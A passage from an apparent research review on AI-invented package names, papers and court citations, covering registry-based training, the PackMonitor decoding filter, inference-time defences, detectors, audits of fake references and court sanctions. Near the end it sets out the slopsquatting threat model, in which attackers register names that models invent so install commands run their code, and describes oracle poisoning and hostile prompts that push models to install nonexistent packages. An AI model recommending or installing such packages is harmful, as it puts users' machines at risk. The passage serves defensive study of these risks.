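Training on checkable claims could make a model more honest in general, leave its other claims unchanged, or make them worse. Some evidence supports each possibility, but little of it concerns claims that something exists.

The best evidence for a general improvement is that abstention carries over to new kinds of question. Chen and colleagues trained their model on open-ended requests, and it then abstained more on short factual questions and multiple-choice science questions. Ren and colleagues used mainly English reference texts, but their DeepSeek model also gave fewer wrong answers to a set of Chinese questions, down from 68.3% to 58.3%. They suggest that the model learned a habit of verification that doesn't depend on the language. A simpler explanation is that it became more willing to refuse, since refusals on the Chinese questions rose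 from 25.7% to 35.0%. In both studies, the new questions still asked for the kind of facts that the reward had checked.

A side experiment by Ren and colleagues comes closer to directly testing whether honesty spreads from claims the reward checks to claims it doesn't. They rewarded a model for correct format and for well-supported statements in its reasoning, but not for correct final answers or for refusing. If honesty had spread, the final answers should have improved. On SimpleQA, 80.7% of them were wrong, compared with 74.0% when the researchers rewarded format alone. The test used 300 questions and one small model, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

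When they did the reverse, rewarding right answers and refusals without checking the reasoning, 60.7% were wrong, nearly as low as the full method's 57.7%. When they kept everything else but deducted a point for refusing, 78.7% were wrong. So the gain on these questions came mainly from rewarding the model for admitting ignorance, and the fact-checking added little.

The errors that remain after training may also be harder to find. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They asked volunteers to judge statements about each image within 20 seconds, and used the results to separate obvious errors, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, from elusive ones, which may include calling a boat wooden when its material is hard to make out.

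They then trained models, rewarding only correct answers. One model's error rate fell from 47% to 19% on the obvious questions, and from 67% to 43% on the elusive ones. Ten people examined 100 false descriptions the model produced before training and 100 it produced after. They caught 70% of the earlier errors and 60% of the later ones.

Training may have removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the hard-to-spot ones, which would leave a higher proportion of hard-to-spot errors even if the model hadn't learned to deceive. Users may still be better off overall, because the error rate across all the test questions fell from 39% to 23%. If people detected errors across all those questions at the same rates as in the descriptions, they would have missed about 9 errors per 100 answers after training, down from about 12, though each remaining error would be more likely to go unnoticed.

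Pang and colleagues could counter the effect because they knew which errors people tend to miss. When they penalised mistakes on those questions more heavily, people caught 77% of the errors that remained. "Elusive" meant hard for a person to spot in 20 seconds, but the training program had the right answer to every question and rewarded correct answers to both kinds. The study therefore doesn't show what happens to claims that no reward covers.

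Training against a registry could have a similar effect. If a model stops inventing papers and starts misdescribing real ones, its errors become harder to catch, because a reader has to open the source instead of looking up the title. Su and colleagues' reference check would not detect this change, but the support score that Shao and colleagues use would detect at least some of it, since it depends on what the cited passages say.

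It is unclear whether training a model not to invent packages makes it more honest about other things. Spracklen and colleagues did not test whether their trained models invented fewer papers or people, or admitted more often that they didn't know something. Training changed how the smaller model responds to general instructions, so side effects are plausible, but they could be good or bad. The method also rewards the model only for naming a real package, never for saying that it doesn't know of a suitable one. Rewarding such admissions accounted for most of the improvement that Ren and colleagues found.

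## Checking names outside the model

After training, models still invent some package names. PackMonitor, a program by Liu and colleagues, lets none through in the install commands it watches, without retraining the model. Such a check may make it unnecessary to train models not to invent packages, but it guarantees only that a name is on a list.

### How PackMonitor works

A chatbot's answer mixes prose, code and commands, most of which PackMonitor doesn't need to check. It reads the answer as the model writes it and looks for lines in code blocks that begin with `pip install`. Once the model has written those two words, PackMonitor treats the rest of the line as package names and restricts what the model can write. If the command names several packages, PackMonitor checks each one.

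Liu and colleagues converted PyPI's list, which then had 706,618 names, into a map of every sequence of characters that leads to a listed name. Suppose the list had only three names: `tabula`, `tabula-py` and `tabulate`. Once the model has written `tabula`, it can end the name there or continue towards one of the other two. PackMonitor sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest:

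new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of all permitted tokens

The model can write a space or start a new line only when the characters so far form a complete name from the list.

Liu and colleagues tested five models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 rounds of coding tasks. The models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they named without PackMonitor, and none with it. This shows that the software works as designed, but the result was almost certain in advance because a model that can only finish listed names cannot invent one.

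Even with a complete list, the guarantee applies only to `pip install` commands in a chat. Liu and colleagues haven't yet covered requirements files, Dockerfiles (which describe how to set up a machine), the settings for automated tests, or coding agents that install packages themselves.

PackMonitor added only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to the average answer, or 7–28%. The paper gives a worst case of around 0.2 seconds, but its timings for CodeLlama show a rise from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds. Building the map takes over four seconds, so the program builds it once and stores it. All five models scored the same on HumanEval with and without PackMonitor, but those exercises rarely call for an install command, so the program had little to do.

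### When no listed name fits

Once a model has written `pip install`, PackMonitor makes it name a package, even if PyPI has nothing suitable for the task. The model can still say that it knows of no suitable package, but only outside the command. Liu and colleagues counted how many names were valid but did not measure whether the packages suited the tasks.

The model may not even end up with the listed name it considers most likely. *AdapTrack* (2025) traces this to blocking one token at a time, which changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to a suitable listed package and a 60% chance to starting an invented name. Suppose also that one obscure listed package starts the same way as the invented name, and that the model, having got that far, gives only a 1% chance to finishing the obscure package's name. If a program let the model write whole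 names and discarded the invented ones, it would end up with the suitable package nearly every time:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01) ≈ 98.5%

A program that blocks tokens gets a different result. The model still starts the invented name 60% of the time, because the name of an obscure listed package starts the same way, and it then has to finish with that package's name. It recommends the suitable package only 40% of the time.

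According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion is large when the permitted tokens had little probability to begin with. A model that is confident of an invented name gives the permitted tokens little probability.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) defends this kind of restriction. If the prompt, the output format and the model's reasoning stay the same, ruling out invalid answers generally improves performance, because their probability moves to valid ones. This is a good argument as long as a wrong package is no worse than an invented one. For someone installing software, a wrong package can be worse, because the command succeeds and installs a stranger's code, whereas a command naming an unregistered package fails and the user learns that something is wrong.

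A program can also refuse a name without choosing a replacement. *YUL* (2026) does this for coding agents in the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions. It blocks an invented package before the agent can add it to the project's list of dependencies, a route that PackMonitor doesn't cover. It also doesn't push the model towards a name that merely starts the same way, though the agent still has to decide what to do next.

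### Defences that persuade but do not block

Other defences try to make invented names less likely while the model is in use, without ruling them out. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these defences on eight small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust), they had GPT-4o-mini turn descriptions of popular packages into 1,000 coding prompts. They then repeated the test with hostile prompts that told the model to install and use a nonexistent package.

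The table gives the average share of invented names across the 32 combinations of model and language. Some averages are calculated from the paper's individual rates.

| Defence | What it does | Invented names, ordinary prompts | Invented names, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Retrieval | Adds information from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |
| Self-Refine | Has the model review and revise its answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
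| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most probable token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Nudging | Lets another model supply tokens when the main one is unsure | 26.5% | 73.8% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a stronger model rates higher than a weaker one | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Uses DoLa's method, but only on selected tokens | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that a model's late layers rate higher than its early ones | 38.0% | 84.9% |

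Retrieval did best on average. It cut the rate by about half in Python and about two thirds in Ruby and Rust, but raised it from 23% to 36% in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect that the search index for npm, or the way they set it up, caused the increase. Self-Refine's effect depended heavily on the model. It helped Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages, but the larger DeepSeek model did worse with it in three of the four.

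With hostile prompts, even the best defence left more than half the names invented. Changing how the software picks tokens can't help much here, because none of these methods checks whether the package exists, and the prompt instructs the model to use it.

Some defences also made the output worse. When Djire and colleagues asked for whole programs, nudging left 29% of one DeepSeek model's Rust programs with syntax errors. Ordinary and greedy decoding produced almost no syntax errors in six of the eight models. Methods that alter the choice of tokens, however, reduced "code smells", patterns that suggest poor design. Contrastive decoding cut the number of Python packages the models named from about 80,000 to 24,500, but the share they invented rose slightly. Among the defences that Djire and colleagues also scored for useful recommendations, greedy decoding gave the best balance.

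Leading models have far lower rates. Churilov found that five of them invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. But the comparison shows that checking a model's answer protects much better than giving the model better information. The check can also go wrong if its list of real names is incomplete. When Djire and colleagues left Python's built-in modules, such as `math`, off the list, the measured rate of invention rose from 24.7% to 32.3%. A filter with the same gap would reject correct code.

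### Real packages that do something else

A model may suggest `pip install tabula` to a programmer who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The command works, but PyPI's *tabula* page describes the package as "Ascii table". It formats text and has nothing to do with PDFs. The right package is `tabula-py`, which programs import under the name `tabula`, so the mistake is easy to make. tabula-py's *FAQ* has an entry for people whose program fails because they installed `tabula`, with instructions to remove that package and install `tabula-py`.

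PackMonitor would allow `tabula`, and training against PyPI's list would reinforce it. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that Raj and Sahu had flagged and found that all four exist but are the wrong packages to install. For example, the `haystack` on PyPI searches a running program's memory, but when a model recommends `haystack`, the intended package is usually a framework for building applications with language models.

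Running the program would expose the mistake with `tabula`, because the package has no `read_pdf` function to import. But the programmer would learn this only after installing the package. If an attacker had registered the name, harmful code might already have run.

Half of the names Raj and Sahu flagged were on PyPI, but that share probably overstates how often models choose a wrong package. Their detector collects names from import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags it raised on packages listed on PyPI, 54 were for six names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, that are also import names of well-known projects. For example, `import tabula` is correct code for anyone who has installed `tabula-py`. The published counts don't separate imports from install commands, so it is unclear how many of the 54 were mistakes.

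Raj and Sahu's detector has a table of 24 import names and the packages they belong to, but it checks the table only when PyPI has no package under the name it looked up. They chose this rule, which causes more false alarms, because automatically excusing every name in the table would also excuse a package that an attacker had registered under one of those names.

### Asking a second model

Raj and Sahu also tested whether a stronger model could take over when a weaker one kept failing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 300 Python requests, about a third of them designed to provoke inventions. It produced code without any flagged package on 186 of them at the first attempt, and another try fixed 28 more. Raj and Sahu passed 85 of the remaining 86 to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, which failed on 71 of them (84%). The two models often invented the same names for the same prompts.

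Raj and Sahu conclude that a backup model should come from a different family. This is plausible, but they did not test such a model. The 85 requests were also the hardest, so a model from another family might have failed them too. If both models named the same real package, such as `faiss`, the detector would probably flag it both times, so some of the repeated failures may be false alarms.

The larger model wrote new answers instead of checking the old ones, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well one model can catch another's inventions. But it gives a reason to doubt such checks, because a model that would invent the same name may well accept it from another model.

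Churilov's results suggest that switching model families would only partly help. He compared the names invented by five models in pairs, and on average 22% of a pair's combined list came from both models. All five models, from four companies, invented 104 names in common. A registry lookup would catch each of these names unless someone had registered it.

### What age, maintainers and downloads add

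A detector can look beyond a package's name to its history. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built one that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. If an imported package is missing from PyPI, the detector reports a 98% chance that the model invented it. If the package exists but first appeared within the past 180 days, the detector looks for three warning signs:

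- It has had only one release (40%).
- It names no author (30%).
- Its summary is empty or a single word (25%).

If several apply, the detector reports the highest figure. Hillah and colleagues say that these three percentages are their own judgement, not measurements. The figures change as people investigate the flags. For example, the detector treats the 30% as if people had already checked ten packages and found three bad. If people checked 20 more flagged packages and found them all harmless, the figure would drop to 3/30, or 10%.

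The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 Python programs from six models. The 1,134 programs for realistic tasks contained no invented imports. Those tasks typically ask for a well-known library, which leaves the model little to choose, so this result doesn't contradict Churilov's rates. The other 600 programs came from prompts that named obscure or made-up libraries, and 244 of them imported something that didn't exist.

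Checking package histories added ten flags, all at 30%, on two young packages that the prompts had asked for by name. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious, and they suggest that a flag at 30% should lead to a review rather than a block. The test shows that the detector can flag packages that a lookup accepts, but it included no known hostile packages, so it doesn't show whether the detector would catch them.

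An age check is most useful against an attacker who has just registered a name. It wouldn't flag `tabula`, whose last release was in 2012. A download count wouldn't help either. The package's page on Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, part of an open index of software, shows 32,992 downloads in a month. Some of those may well come from people who wanted `tabula-py`, and their mistakes would make `tabula` look more trustworthy.

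Raj and Sahu's classifier did flag `tabula`, with a probability of 57%. About 82% of its decision depends on two features, the number of maintainers and whether the entry links to GitHub. A one-line rule based on those two alone worked just as well. But PyPI's public data usually omits the maintainers, so small legitimate projects can look suspicious, and new ones can look that way for months. An attacker might also be able to make a malicious package look legitimate, which Raj and Sahu did not test.

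None of these signals shows whether a package does what the task needs. PyPI warns that it "cannot guarantee the quality, security or suitability of any given package". A name also doesn't show where the software will come from. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports that coding agents notice bad names far more often than untrustworthy sources, and that a security prompt combined with an automatic check of name, source and version closes most of the gap.

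### Filter, train or both?

The main argument for training is that a filter doesn't change the model's tendency to invent names. Invented names can still reach a developer who runs the same model without the filter, or who copies a name from a sentence the filter doesn't check. Spracklen and colleagues use adaptive unlearning to change the model itself, so the change is present wherever the model is used.

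The argument for a filter is that training doesn't eliminate invented names. Even at the lowest rate Spracklen and colleagues report, a model would invent 26 of every 1,000 packages it named. A lookup could catch all of those that nobody had registered.

Liu and colleagues' evidence that training damages a model's coding comes from supervised fine-tuning, an older method that lowered one model's HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7% and another's from 18.3% to 4.3%. Adaptive unlearning did much less harm, which weakens this objection. The two teams used different models and prompts, so their rates of invention can't be compared directly.

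The two approaches could also complement each other. If training makes listed names more likely, a filter like PackMonitor has to intervene less often and distorts the model's choices less when it does. But both accept any package on the list, and combining them doesn't fix that.

A filter can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Without a filter, a model with no knowledge of a suitable package may invent a name, and the user learns of the problem when the command fails. With PackMonitor, the same model produces a command that works, so the user sees fewer errors even though the model is no more honest about the limits of its knowledge.

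Whether a filter is enough for packages depends mainly on two things researchers could measure. The first is how many invented names reach a computer by routes the filter doesn't check. If nearly all pass through a single install command, training adds little protection. The second is how often the package a model names with the filter on does what was needed. If the model often names unrelated packages, a filter that rejects the command would be safer than one that completes it.

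With PackMonitor, a company can replace PyPI's list with its own list of approved packages. This strengthens the case for a filter because somebody has vetted every package on the list, although a vetted package may still be wrong for the task.

The published tests don't show that training alone is enough. Researchers would still need to show that models rarely invent names on tasks unlike those used in training, and that attackers could not exploit the invented names that remain.

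A strict filter isn't an option for papers and people because no complete list of them exists. Training a model to invent fewer of them would therefore be more useful than training it to invent fewer packages, since a lookup can catch most of the invented packages that training misses.

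## Invented and misdescribed sources in courts and journals

Lawyers and researchers have put thousands of references to non-existent works into court filings and published papers, where others can find and count them. The counts show some of the harm invented sources do outside experiments. They are also relevant to the objection that existence is the wrong thing to check. A court or journal that removed every invented source would still have misdescribed ones, which take longer to find.

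### How many court decisions involve invented cases?

*Mata v. Avianca* brought the problem to wide attention. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers pointed out that the cases did not exist, but Mata's lawyers kept defending them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", Castel wrote. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts have started quoting that line to other lawyers.

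The best-known list of later cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It included 2,184 decisions from around the world by 10 October 2026. Six weeks later the total was 2,334, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

A decision qualifies for the list if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than briefly and finds, or at least implies, that somebody relied on invented or otherwise false material. An accusation by the other side is not normally enough. The list therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but did not write about. Coverage is also better for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The total is therefore a minimum count.

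Charlotin includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed, so the count isn't a strict minimum. Still, the list seems to contain few errors. Stanford CIS (2025), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, checked 117 US entries involving lawyers and other legal staff and removed one duplicate and two cases that involved people without a lawyer.

National counts are smaller. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. A Canadian count includes 211 citations to non-existent cases in 111 decisions. The 211 can't be compared directly with Charlotin's and Lee's figures, because they count the disputes in which fake citations appeared.

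These figures can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI. Charlotin started the list to find out whether hallucinations were an issue, and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The number of cases may also be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He mainly credits better models and tools. But some of the fall could be an illusion, because he keeps finding older decisions. His list grew by 150 between 10 October and the date of Robert's article, but only 117 of its entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were earlier decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably keep rising for a while.

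### Who files them, and what courts do about it

Most of the people caught in the United States have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's list in October and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 were for people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers is growing quickly, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

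The penalties are mostly modest. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, counting the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median sum is $3,000, and the largest is $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. Judges often punish lawyers more for covering up the mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

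Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file fake citations still win "because they were right on the merits" (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). The same story reports a January ruling in which Linda Kevins, a New York judge, said that fake cases waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may damage the reputation of the judges named as having written them.

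At worst, a judge believes invented citations. In Georgia in 2025, a trial judge sided with a party whose citations AI had apparently invented, and an appeals court threw out the order. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, calls it the first known ruling of its kind. Judges also use AI themselves. A January 2026 entry from India on Charlotin's list identifies the judge as the AI user and records four invented cases.

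Florida's courts have responded with a rule that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer can confirm that each case exists by looking it up. "Accurately cited" could mean only that the volume and page are correct, or it could also mean that the filing correctly reports what the case says. A lawyer would have to read the case to meet the broader requirement.

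Courts could act against both invented and misdescribed sources before any rule about AI. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, for example, anyone who files a brief certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in existing law. A real case doesn't provide that support if the brief misdescribes it. This may be why the *Fletcher* court decided against requiring a special AI certificate for all filings after considering it.

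### Invented references in published papers

No judge rules on the references in a scientific paper, so researchers have had to go looking for the fake ones. One of the largest audits is by Yin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. As Denny and colleagues describe the method, it compares how often references failed to match a known publication before and after language models came into use. In outline:

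invented references ≈ (share unmatched now − share unmatched before) × number of references now

The subtraction is meant to remove real papers that go unmatched because of typing errors and gaps in the indexes. It works if those problems are about as common as they used to be. This gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025, but doesn't identify which of the unmatched references are invented. The estimate would be too high if authors had started citing more things that indexes don't cover, such as blog posts, although Yin and colleagues regard it as conservative.

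The invented references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. They are more common in fields that took up AI quickly, in papers whose wording looks AI-assisted, and among small teams and early-career authors. They also disproportionately credit men and scholars who are already prominent.

Smaller audits can check each suspect by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, went through all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops. Software extracted 741,656 references from the PDFs. The researchers kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and compared the titles with four databases using this score:

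similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other) ÷ (length of the longer title)

The researchers flagged a reference as suspect if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, which left 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. They then searched for these references by hand and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one bad reference.

They confirmed fake references in 295 papers, about a tenth of those under suspicion. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.3% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true numbers are probably higher, because a fake reference to a medical journal, for example, would not have been flagged.

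Peer review seems to stop some of these papers but not most. Between 24% and 30% of the manuscripts that authors made public during the 2025 review rounds contained a suspect reference, compared with 18% of the papers published that year. The comparison is rough because these suspect references are unconfirmed and only about a fifth of authors made their manuscripts public. About two thirds of the confirmed papers had only one or two suspect references out of about 40, and a reviewer who doesn't know that part of the field has little chance of spotting them.

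Kim and colleagues report that the checking company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In computing education, Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references, examined 464 suspicious ones, and confirmed 30 false references in 14 papers, including seven in one paper. At the field's largest conference, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had at least one.

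These percentages are not strictly comparable because the audits define "hallucinated" differently. Sakai and colleagues count a reference to a real paper as hallucinated if at least two important details are wrong, such as the authors and the venue. Denny and colleagues count one if any detail is provably false. Of their 30 references, 13 were to papers that don't exist. The other 17 were misdescribed sources by the definitions used here, with real titles but wrong details, always including at least one false author. One of the 17 credits a real paper, with the right venue and DOI, to three well-known researchers who had nothing to do with it. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding about who gets the extra credit.

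The four audits only compared titles, authors and page numbers with other records. They did not check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers misreported each other's work long before chatbots did. Denny and colleagues point to a 2021 study of papers on pass rates in programming courses, which found that authors did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the work they cited.

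### An invented paper with its own record

Fake references can also make later checks less reliable. Sakai and colleagues traced a reference to a paper, supposedly published at ACL in 2024, on tricking language models into ignoring their safety rules. The listed authors published no such paper there, and the researchers could find nothing with a similar title anywhere. Yet the reference has its own entry and identifier in Google Scholar, and other papers cite it.

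How it got there is unclear. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other people's reference lists, so one fake citation may have been enough to create the record. An author who then found the entry and copied it would have cited an invented paper without using a language model. A program that treated a Google Scholar listing as proof of existence would also accept the paper. This has the same effect as oracle poisoning but doesn't require an attacker.

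A wrong detail about a real paper can spread even further. Sakai and colleagues found that database entries for one well-known AI safety paper omitted its first author or gave the wrong arXiv number, and that hundreds of later citations had copied the wrong number.

Legal databases have a similar problem, because a judge who sanctions a lawyer for citing a fake case usually names the case, and its name enters the permanent record in a genuine opinion. According to UNC Law Library, the publisher Lexis was beginning in mid-2026 to put a notice at the top of such opinions warning of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

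Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic punishment because innocent authors can pick up a fake reference this way. They would give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes afterwards. Others are stricter. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that some computing education venues now reject such papers without review. The case for leniency is good when a paper has one bad reference that also appears in a public database, but much weaker for the paper with seven bad references.

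### Tools that cite real documents and still get them wrong

Connecting a model to a library, so that it doesn't have to work from memory, does not always stop it from hallucinating. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested in 2024 had such a connection, but they still hallucinated on 17–33% of questions. That range includes errors about real sources as well as invented cases. Most of the errors were probably about real sources, as in the *Casey* answer, because the tools answer from real documents, but the headline figures don't separate the two kinds. The tools have also changed since the test.

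Errors of this kind reach courts. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the owner of Westlaw. The appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found 117 entries on Charlotin's list that involve US lawyers and name the AI tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of these name a product made for lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These counts are weak evidence about which tools are safer, because most entries don't identify the tool and nobody knows how many lawyers use each one.

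*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested general models and comes closer to separating the two kinds of error. The researchers wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and continued each into a conversation, since early mistakes tend to lead to more. The models had to give a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then searched for the source, downloaded the full text where it could, including PDFs, and assessed whether the text supported the claim.

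The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Fan and colleagues highlight that failures of "content grounding", where the cited material doesn't support the model's claims, persist at high rates even with search.

Opus 4.5 is no longer the newest Claude model, and its successors may well do better, but the evidence on more recent models is less exact. Hicks describes a 2026 test by Harvey, a legal AI company, of AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. They also conceded points unnecessarily and dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A dropped argument leaves nothing on the page to check, so a lawyer who knows the case has to notice that it's missing.

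### Are misdescribed sources replacing invented ones?

The *Fletcher* court wrote in February 2026 that fake cases, which are easier to recognise, are now often replaced by false quotations or statements of law "attributed to real cases". *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the passage as a sign that the errors are getting harder to discover.

In September 2025 a Texas judge dismissed a motion because the lawyer had misdescribed at least six of the cases it cited, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025).

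But such errors had not overtaken invented cases when the *Fletcher* court wrote. In incidents up to mid-December 2025, fabricated citations were still the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, as Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found. Charlotin's entries for the following weeks look similar. He records the type of each error, and the 50 most recent decisions on the list when it stood at 979, all from the second half of January 2026 or a few days before, divide like this:

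| What the entry records | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Only invented authorities or documents | 27 |
| Invented ones, and also false quotations or misrepresented material | 20 |
| Only false quotations or misrepresented material | 3 |

Of these 50 decisions, 94% involved something invented and 46% involved a false quotation or a misrepresentation. Most of the latter also involved something invented. Checking whether the cited cases exist would have missed all the errors in only three decisions, and some of the errors in another 20.

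The table probably understates misdescription, because a judge who can't find a cited case already has enough reason to reject the brief and need not read the cases that do exist. For example, the entry for *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of the 50, records a single fabricated case. But when Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking program, it found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations that the court had not addressed.

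Fifty decisions from one fortnight can't show a trend, and the share of each type by year would be more useful. Even that would need careful reading. Suppose that lawyers' briefs contain 60 invented cases and 40 misdescribed ones, and that better tools then prevent 50 of the inventions. The misdescribed share rises from 40% to 80%, although there are no more misdescribed cases than before:

before: 40 ÷ (60 + 40) = 40%

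after: 40 ÷ (10 + 40) = 80%

The most common error in these briefs is now a misdescribed case, but this does not show that preventing invented cases caused the misdescriptions.

A model that would once have made up the perfect precedent may, when it has to cite something real, attach the same claim to the nearest case it can find, which would increase the number of misdescribed cases. This is plausible, and the same worry applies to training a model against a registry, but neither Charlotin's list nor *HalluHard* shows it happening. Both are consistent with the simpler explanation that better tools remove inventions and leave the number of misdescriptions about the same.

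Where invented material has demonstrably turned into misdescription, people made the change. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a letter from a Delaware judge to the lawyers in a case, describes a brief that a law firm revised with AI and filed without checking. Five days later the other side pointed out made-up citations, quotations and legal principles. The next day the firm submitted a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements themselves.

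One of them concerned *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real case from 2002. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but still cited the case for the idea that people who manage a company usually have a financial interest in its success. The case is about spending company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. The lawyer nevertheless told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and support the argument. A text search would have exposed the false quotation, but once the quotation marks were removed, somebody had to read the case to find the error.

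The lawyers in *Couvrette* had similarly deleted the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that those cases were supposed to prove, and the court called this a cover-up.

### Which does more harm?

An invented case is easy to expose because a search won't find it, as the airline's lawyers discovered in *Mata*. A real case cited for the wrong point will pass the same search, and a quick skim may even confirm that it deals with a related area of law, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns. Someone has to read the opinion to check whether it supports the argument. The other side's lawyers may do that, and their client pays for the time. People without a lawyer often can't, and neither can a reviewer who has one evening to check 40 references.

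That makes a misdescribed source more likely to go undetected, but an invented one can be worse in other ways. A model can invent a case whose ruling and facts fit the argument exactly, whereas a real case may fit badly enough to make a judge suspicious. The Georgia order shows that a fake can succeed too if nobody looks it up. A reader who goes back to a misdescribed source can read it and may correct the mistake, while a reader looking for an invented paper may spend a long time confirming that it doesn't exist.

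Once a court finds the error, the consequences are much the same for invented and misdescribed cases. The Texas motion failed because it misdescribed real cases, and plenty of others have failed because they cited fake ones. The number of undetected errors of each kind matters more. For invented cases, someone could estimate this by running old filings through a lookup and having a person check the unmatched citations. For misdescribed ones, a lawyer would have to read every case cited in a sample of filings. Charlotin's list can't be used to estimate either number, since it includes only errors that a judge noticed.

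Preventing inventions is worthwhile even if misdescriptions stay as common as they are. It would have spared the courts most of the 50 disputes from January 2026, at least in part, and it would stop fake papers from acquiring records that mislead the next author. But until now, a fake case has often led someone to read the rest of the brief, which is how the misdescriptions in those 20 mixed filings came to light. If models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, opponents and judges will lose that clue and may miss more of the remaining errors.

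## How attackers use invented package names

Unlike an invented court case, an invented software package can become real, because anyone can publish a package under the name a model made up. An install command that would have failed then puts a stranger's code on the user's computer. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested the word "slopsquatting" for this practice in April 2025, after "slop", slang for careless AI output.

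In the threat model that Spracklen and colleagues published with their first measurements, the attacker can use the same models as the victims but can't alter them, and can publish packages on PyPI or npm. The victims trust the model and install what it recommends without checking properly. The attacker doesn't have to contact them or know who they are. Churilov adds that publishing takes only an email address, and that neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a Python or JavaScript package can run any code its publisher chose, and if a victim builds the package into other software, the users of that software get it too.

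When an attacker registers an invented package name, this also defeats the simplest defence, which is to look the name up, because a lookup will then find the package. PackMonitor would allow the name, and training a model against the registry would reinforce its use of that name (oracle poisoning).

### Older attacks that use misleading names

Attackers registered misleading package names long before language models wrote code. Spracklen and colleagues cite more than 1,200 documented attacks of this general kind over six years.

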